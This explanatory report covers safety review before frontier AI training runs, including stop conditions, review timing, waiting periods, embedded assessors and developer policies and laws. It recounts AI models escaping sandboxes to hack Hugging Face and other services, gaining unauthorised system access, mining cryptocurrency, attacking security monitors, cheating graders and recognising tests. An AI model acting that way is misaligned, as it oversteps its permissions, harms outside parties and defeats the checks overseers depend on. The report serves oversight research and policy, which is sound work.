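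In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then had 30 more minutes to judge it. In November, the company said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the August limits still applied, about an hour could pass between the flag and the stop, nearly all of it before anyone gave the order.

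An hour is too long for some failures, so the most serious conditions should stop a run without waiting for a person. For example, OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

A run may also have to stop when nothing has gone wrong in it. OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if new information, such as the discovery of a security flaw, undermines the safety case. To do this, the company must know which runs rely on which claims. If twelve safety cases all assume that the same sandbox is secure, a register should list all twelve beside that assumption.

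Stopping a run does not remove what it has already produced. OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that it can undo the effects. According to IT之家, these uses include generating data and grading other models' work. None of these steps guarantees safety, and in September 2026 an incident occurred in an OpenAI run that already had a safety case.

### Listing what could go wrong

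A team can build much of its safety case by listing its assumptions about the run and asking what would follow if each were false. It then decides what evidence would show that an assumption had failed, what result would stop the run, and what would have to change before a restart. It should do this before the run starts, because money already spent and exciting early results make stopping harder.

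The table gives one possible list for the three-week self-play run, with invented limits. As before, the team forecasts a score of 60 on the hazardous-skills test, with a standard deviation of 16, and the capability threshold is 72.

| Assumption | If it is false | Stop when | Restart when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents only ordinary programming and networking tasks | Training strengthens its hacking skills | A daily sample of 200 tasks includes one that practises attacks | The team has fixed the task generator and gone back to a checkpoint from before such tasks appeared |
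| The grader rewards only correct solutions | The model learns to cheat | More than 5% of a sample of accepted solutions are wrong | The team has repaired the grader and repeated the check |
| The sandbox has no route to outside systems | The model can act on real systems | The model makes any outside contact (automatic stop) | Someone outside the team has found the cause and tested the repair |
| Staff answer alerts at night | Harmful actions continue for hours | An urgent alert goes unanswered for 15 minutes (automatic stop) | A second person is on call and a drill has succeeded |
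| The model stays below the capability threshold | The company has a dangerous model without the safeguards it requires | A checkpoint scores 66 or more | Fuller tests show that it is safely below 72, or stronger safeguards are in place |
| Nobody uses the checkpoints for other work | Faults spread to other models | Logs show any other use | The company has traced that use and undone its effects |

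The reviewers should test whether each stop condition would work. For example, if 1% of the invented tasks involved practising attacks, a daily sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% did, the daily chance would fall to 18%, and the team would probably need about four days to find one. If four days of such training is too much, the team needs a larger sample or an automatic filter.

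The condition on the hazardous-skills score needs similar care. The team forecasts about a 35% chance that the final model will score 66 or more, so the team should plan for a possible pause and book evaluators in advance. Measurement error can also trigger a pause. Suppose the team tests the model every three days, and each test has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the model's true score never exceeds 60, there is up to a 15% chance that at least one of seven tests gives a score of 66 or higher. The table therefore allows a restart after fuller tests.

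Several assumptions can fail together. Suppose the sandbox and the monitoring system each have a 2% chance of failing during the run. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. But if half of each system's risk comes from one shared server, that chance rises to about 1%, 25 times as high. A reviewer can find shared dependencies by asking what would stop working if a particular machine, account or person became unavailable.

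The team's list of ways the run could fail will be incomplete, and the dissent report can help estimate how much is missing. Suppose the team lists 12 failures and the dissenter, without seeing that list, writes down 10, including 6 that the team also listed. Biologists estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples, and the same method gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 failures. The two lists contain 16 different failures, so about four are probably missing from both. The true number is likely higher, because colleagues tend to think of the same obvious problems and overlook the obscure ones.

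After stopping a run, the team has to learn enough about the cause to know whether it is safe to restart. OpenAI's guidelines suggest repeating parts of training with one element removed, or many times from the same point, to see when the behaviour recurs. OpenAI also wants staff to get regular updates during an investigation and to be able to request the raw records. It wants to warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings afterwards.

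Anthropic's alignment science blog describes a looser procedure for fine-tuning. The team quickly identifies an approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again with what it has learned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the team changes the plan. Repeated attempts may produce a model whose fault the monitors can't detect, instead of one without the fault. A review can reduce this risk by allowing only, say, two restarts before the team has to submit a new safety case, and by withholding some tests from the team until the end.

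### How long a review needs

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review focused on alignment for its Mythos Preview model, and completed it before staff could use the model more widely as an agent inside the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's own risk report, notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in later, monitored internal use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked systems, and acknowledged that these were hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

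This review controlled access to a model that already existed, so it came too late to affect the decision to train it. It did come before the internal agent work, and it gave Anthropic a chance to block or limit that work. Later monitoring evidently caught some of what the review had missed.

A short review can collect too little evidence to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model takes a harmful action about once in 10,000 hours of agent work. If evaluators run 200 copies for 24 hours, they collect 4,800 hours of work and have a 38% chance of seeing the action at least once. To have a 95% chance, they would need about 30,000 hours, which would take the 200 copies a little over six days.

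Running more copies would help evaluators find rare behaviour, but not behaviour that depends on how long a task has been running. No copy in a 24-hour test can reach the third day of a task. OpenAI notes that its long-running models can act for hours, days or even weeks, so a monitor has to follow all of the work. In one case, a model spent an hour on an obstacle that had made earlier models give up. If the planned tasks last a week, the evaluators need to observe at least some tasks for a week.

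Running a test for longer may not help if the model recognises the test, because the extra time could produce more of the same misleading good behaviour. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

Two published standards allow much longer than a day. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, the same amount of time is often necessary for substantially novel systems. In 2025, METR had four weeks of access to GPT-5 before its release and spent about three of them evaluating it.

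Those periods are for testing finished models, which takes longer than reading a plan. For the self-play run, reviewers might need a few days to read the safety case and the dissent report, and longer if testers still have to attack the sandbox. The review should last until the slowest evidence the decision depends on is ready, but for a new kind of agent that evidence may not exist until the run is under way.

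Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should rely more on staged use, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A developer can apply this to training by letting approvals expire. The reviewers could approve the first three days of the self-play run with no night-time operation, read the logs, and then decide on the next week. Each stage would give them evidence they could not get by reading beforehand. But the model is already acting during those three days, so the first stage has to be safe even if the reviewers' main assumptions are wrong.

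### Waiting periods

A minimum waiting period is simpler than a review, since an outsider needs only two dates to check it. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists such a speed limit among Amodei's five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

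Such a wait interrupts the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next and gives people time to find problems before the model can affect its successor. Fourteen days is about 10 business days, half the testing time the two standards suggest. Sixty to 90 days is about 43 to 64 business days, enough for a full evaluation and at least one repetition after a repair.

Another proposal from November 2026 would have developers file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the file's contents. Filing the hash gives the auditor dated evidence that a particular checkpoint existed and makes it hard for a company to substitute a different model later. But any further training changes the hash, so the rules would have to specify when an updated model counts as a new one and must wait again.

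*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the more familiar approach of delaying public release, unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. A company that holds back a release for four months can use the model during that time to build a stronger one.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | Using a new model to improve the next one for two weeks | The run that produced the new model |
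| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Using a much stronger model to build its successor for two to three months | The same, and smaller steps that do not count as "much stronger" |
| Filing a hash with an auditor | Swapping or backdating a checkpoint unnoticed | Training and use of the model |
| Delaying public release | Misuse by outside customers during the delay | Internal deployment and further training |

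These measures all apply after a checkpoint exists, so they don't include a review of the run's plan and can't change how the run began. A wait also has little value if nobody uses it to examine the model. Waits and prior review work best together when the review of the next run can't finish until the wait is over, so that the reviewers can use what the evaluators found.

### The company as its own reviewer

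Everyone in OpenAI's procedure, from the author of the safety case to the veto holders, works for the company that wants the run to succeed. Reporting lines may add to this conflict of interest. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article from July 2026, describes a reorganisation that put safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If the head of safety still works within that structure, vetoing a run could mean blocking a superior's project.

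In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told The Next Web that the leaders of that research all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). One advantage of placing safety staff close to research is that they hear about new experiments earlier.

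Some employees doubt that their managers weigh the risks fairly. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarizes a November Axios report, describes staff at both companies who accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture of rushing from launch to launch rather than the lack of any particular rule.

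Culture matters most for the dissent report, because its author has to criticise colleagues in writing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that OpenAI has made this harder. The company dismissed all three in October 2026; Jasmine Wang had helped lead its safety-case programme. They say that they acted within the company's norms and that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of an employment dispute, but whoever was right, an employee who can't tell what conduct led to a dismissal may write a milder dissent report.

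They urge OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, who would work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn this by questioning the model.

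*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, adds that assessors who work on site can get deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating disagreements. The assessors would examine at least how internal agents are monitored, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

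In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest RL run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control. Transluce will study OpenAI's alignment evaluations for six weeks and may read safety-case documentation.

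The assessors have some protection against pressure. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment for the work, will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

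OpenAI still keeps considerable control. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious limit for exploratory runs, whose models may never be released, although the board committee will still see those results.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found the access much narrower than the "employee-like" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,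 and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

The pilots mostly examine models, evaluations and monitoring, and no assessor can stop a run under the published terms. A developer could include outsiders in prior review by asking one of them to write the dissent report for its riskiest runs. Before the run starts, the outsider would need the safety case, the plan and interviews with the team, as well as the right to send the report directly to the board committee. The company's leaders could still approve the run over the outsider's objections, but they would have to respond to someone they don't employ.

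## What published policies and laws require before a run

None of the main company policies and laws that applied in December 2026 clearly requires a developer to finish a safety review before starting an exploratory run. Most call for an assessment when a model is about to reach customers, and some also cover training in progress or use inside the company. The few provisions that can apply earlier depend on what the developer knows when planning the run, such as the compute budget or the ability of the starting model.

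### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its regular Risk Reports cover released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An experiment in which hundreds of agents do AI research autonomously could therefore appear in a report, but perhaps months after it began. Anthropic promises to look back at such decisions and discuss whether they still seem reasonable.

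A new training run does not by itself start an assessment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still hold a run back, because they approve each Risk Report and decide whether it supports Anthropic's development plans. If Anthropic argues mainly that its models add little to the risk its competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

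The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI has plausibly caused the pace of AI progress to double. The first situation is that Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is that there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

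The first commitment covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop, so it could stop a run before it starts. It comes closer than anything else in the policy to requiring prior review. But it depends on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In all other cases, the company remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

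### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical level. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore requires safeguards during further training of Astra, but it did not require them during the training that gave Astra this ability.

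Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI also announced a rule that takes effect before training. Its new monitoring system is compulsory for all RL on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and since 7 August it has covered all use of Astra with tools. A team knows which model it will start from, so it can tell from the plan whether the run needs monitoring. The rule applies regardless of the run's length and includes new scaffolds that give Astra tools.

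OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI therefore tied the new rule to a class of models, so that it does not depend on anyone judging a particular run correctly. The rule requires a safeguard rather than a review, though, so a team can comply without anyone examining its plan. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines would add that examination, but at the end of September the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

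OpenAI wrote its separate Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally. Its commitments on timing are weaker, since risk assessment "may" take place during development, although OpenAI firmly commits to testing before deployment. Two practices described in the framework would also help a reviewer before a run. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it treats a single round of testing as showing the minimum a model can do, because better scaffolds may bring out more.

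### Google and other developers

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. During development, Google checks various checkpoints when a post-training run is complete by comparing their origin, size and benchmark scores with those of the last model it assessed fully. It may also run some quick tests for dangerous abilities. An exploratory RL run could therefore get a check when it ends. Google may do the same for models that are not at the frontier. It tries to use suitable scaffolds in its tests, but the framework does not list a new scaffold among the events that start an assessment.

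The framework's treatment of further training is more worrying. If a model reaches a critical level in hacking, Google must protect the weights adequately before developing the model further, but it has to apply deployment safeguards, such as safety fine-tuning and monitoring, only for external deployment. For models that could automate AI research, Google must also apply these safeguards for high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. These rules make sense for dangers from customers or thieves, but they do little about a model that acts on real systems during training, as ROME did at Alibaba. Google may well monitor such runs anyway, but the framework does not require it to.

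Three other developers' frameworks from 2025 are similar. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, the company would stop development if a model reached the critical risk level and Meta could not reduce the risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework set conditions for deployment, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, published with the safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for suspending development or deployment in the red zone. All three frameworks rely mainly on what a model can already do, so they can more easily interrupt a project than prompt a review of its plan.

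### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. A recital notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training is complete whether they will pass it. A company that has budgeted 6 × 10²⁶ operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run starts, though it does not have to wait for an answer.

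Developers of such models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to set trigger points for quick evaluations throughout a model's life. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation at run time or affordances, such as the tools a model can use. A developer could therefore require a test whenever a team gives a model new tools, which would cover many scaffolds. However, developers largely choose their own trigger points, and they can leave the full assessment until shortly before release. Signatories must also estimate when they will reach the next risk tier, and may continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. When the Code appeared in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only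 the chapter on safety and security.

For exploratory runs, the largest uncertainty in the EU AI Act is its exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that this covers an experiment whose model it never intends to sell. The Commission could reply that the Act mentions risks from development, and that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a developer can't be sure whether the Act applies to a purely internal run. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

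### California and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute used for later fine-tuning and RL counts toward the total. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, they must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

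SB 53 covers work inside the company but leaves the timing of assessments to the developer. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason not to promise to review every risky run beforehand, since they could be fined for missing one. It may also explain why companies keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI does so in its Frontier Governance Framework.

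The main federal text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could include review before a run, which would give auditors a specific requirement to check.

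| Text | What starts an assessment | Can it precede the run? | Do small experiments and scaffolds count? | Who decides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The calendar, or use of a much more capable or riskier model | Delay can, if a "highly capable" model is imminent | Large-scale autonomous research does; most others do not | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Voluntary |
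| OpenAI's 2025 framework and August 2026 monitoring rule | Test results; for monitoring, a starting model at Sol's level or above | Monitoring must be ready; a review is not required | Yes for monitoring: RL of any length on such models, and Astra with tools | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Voluntary |
| Google's framework, version 3.1 | First external deployment; the end of a post-training run | No duty | Some post-training runs do; a scaffold alone does not | Google's internal governance bodies | Voluntary |
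| Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025 texts) | Evidence that a model is near a risk threshold | No clear duty | No clear rule | The developer | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations; trigger points that the developer sets | Notification can; the full assessment can wait until release | Only for models covered by the Act; new affordances can be a trigger | The developer, under Commission supervision | The Act binds; the Code is an optional way to comply |
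| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Only if the framework provides for it | Internal use counts, for models above 10²⁶ operations | The developer; the state can seek fines | Yes |
| White House Accord | Not settled; standards due on 31 January 2027 | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | The companies, with outside auditors | Voluntary |

### How the frameworks scored

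Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already had.

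The median score across the twelve companies was 16% for identifying risks and 17% for analysing and evaluating them, the two lowest of the four areas. Most companies scored close to zero on finding previously unlisted risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. This is a serious gap for exploratory runs, which often need review because of unlisted risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which gives a reviewer little help in setting a probability limit for a run.

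The study also found that companies often used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to describe major steps such as pausing development. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for managing their own risk than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

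The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. These come from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the scoring study, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. The study graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and gave more credit for making a commitment than for its quality. It was published before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and version 3.1 of Google's framework, so its scores are out of date for at least those two companies. Still, Google's exemption for further development and Anthropic's lack of a trigger for new runs suggest that their policies remain weak on what happens before training.

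### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki argued that voluntary company frameworks should become widely mandated safety standards for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

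Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

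The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI might start there because, according to Pachocki's essay, reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable. This is partly for the reasons seen in Astra and partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. Such a threshold suits exploratory work fairly well because a team can measure monitorability on a small version of a new design before training the large one.

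OpenAI suggests tracking progress toward later thresholds with perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower figure means better prediction. Few other measures of ability are as easy to forecast. In the earlier forecasting example, the existing model had a loss of 2.5 and the planned one an expected loss of 2.29, or perplexities of about 12.2 and 9.9. If companies had agreed on a threshold of 10, the developer would know before pretraining that it probably had to demonstrate its safeguards first.

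O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, welcomes OpenAI's publication of its scores but objects that perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose the planned model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with a total loss of 2,290, which is 2.29 per token and a perplexity of about 9.9. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 800 longer tokens has a loss of about 2.86 per token and a perplexity of 17.5, far from the threshold. Companies could correct for tokenization by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and they could agree on a common test text.

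O'Shei's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that perplexity does not closely track autonomy or misuse of tools and can't show what an agent will do with access to a real service. He would test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. RL makes the problem worse because it can greatly improve a model's performance on tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A new scaffold also leaves perplexity unchanged. A developer could reasonably use perplexity to decide which pretraining runs need a review, but would need other triggers for most of the exploratory runs that seem riskiest.

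Downes (2026), in a short comment with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This fairly describes its present effect because, as Constantin notes, OpenAI does not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If companies adopted the principle, however, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further, whereas under most current policies it can continue until a test reveals a problem.

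### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Amodei's November outline for frontier AI legislation includes government power to block risky training, along with the risk assessments, embedded evaluators and waiting periods already described. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, since he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and believes developers can build it safely. Blocking a particular run is a much narrower measure. It would let someone outside the company stop a run before it starts, which no text in the table does.

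David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that a leading company is asking for rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The charge has some force, because a company of Anthropic's size can pay for evaluators and withstand a delay more easily than a smaller rival that has just reached the frontier. But a power to block training would also apply to Anthropic's own runs, and Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, though no law requires it.

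Officials can block a run in advance only if they learn of the plan in time and can judge it. The EU's notification gives them the size of a run, which helps little when the danger comes from a new training method or a set of tools. To use a blocking power, they would need something closer to a safety case, filed early enough for them to read it. Legislators would also have to decide which runs to include. If they define the frontier by compute alone, as the EU and California largely do, the law would not cover a small experiment with an untried method, and the developer's own screening would be the only check on it.

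## How the policies performed, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders had little evidence of how developers' safety policies worked in practice until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents and repeatedly paused or delayed their work. About half of these pauses and delays resulted from incidents, and only one clearly resulted from a written capability threshold.

### Late tests in the early years

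When Anthropic revised its first policy in October 2024, it reported that it had missed one of the policy's testing deadlines by three days. It had also run some tests without standard techniques that might have raised the scores slightly, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The weaker tests were probably the more serious lapse, because a test that understates a model's ability can let the model pass a threshold unnoticed. A test that is three days late still measures the model correctly. The late test was also easier to detect, since Anthropic only had to compare two dates.

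Another early case is Alibaba's ROME, whose developers learned about its cryptocurrency mining from firewall alerts rather than from a safety test.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in what it called a "highly isolated environment". Thousands of agents escaped, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

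OpenAI's published policy did not clearly require a review of this evaluation. The Preparedness Framework called for safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below. The other, an internal research model, did most of the hacking. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not monitor all its work with tools, and its monitoring did not cover this evaluation.

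Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If evaluators had tested checkpoints from that training run for behaviour as well as ability, they might have found the problem before the July evaluation began.

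On the day it discovered the attack, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model it had temporarily withdrawn from employees. It had withdrawn the model because of failures during use, not because of a threshold.

### Astra and the August pause

After the incident, OpenAI halted the riskiest work in its research clusters and, in late July, began its two-week pause in RL training. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This is the clearest public case of a written threshold changing a developer's actions, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

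OpenAI cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't fully separate their effects. The incident seems to have started the RL pause, since the pause began before the announcement about Astra. The threshold probably did more than the incident to keep work on hold afterwards, including the company's largest planned RL run.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts who tested Astra against well-protected software reached the same conclusion.

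OpenAI also based a behavioural test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The framework imposed its strictest requirements on Astra, the more capable model, while Sol, which behaved worse in this test, was below the threshold. That may still be the right priority, since a rare failure by Astra could do more damage, but the result shows that a capability threshold can miss a model's main problem.

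OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In August it had called the run "planned", but in September it wrote of restarting a paused run, so it is unclear whether the hold delayed the start or interrupted training. The company continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, so small size evidently did not exempt an experiment from the new requirements.

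### Anthropic's incidents and its Risk Report

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a partner had set up the test environment incorrectly. On 4 August, AISI reported its own incident with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. In all four cases, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that evaluators could measure what the models could do.

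Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in its system cards, but according to a later assessment by Anthropic, its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

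Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* identifies the paused training as Anthropic's highest-risk RL. The company also reportedly returned Mythos Preview to an earlier checkpoint, discarding some of its RL training. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require any of these steps, because its commitments to delay development apply only to "highly capable" models.

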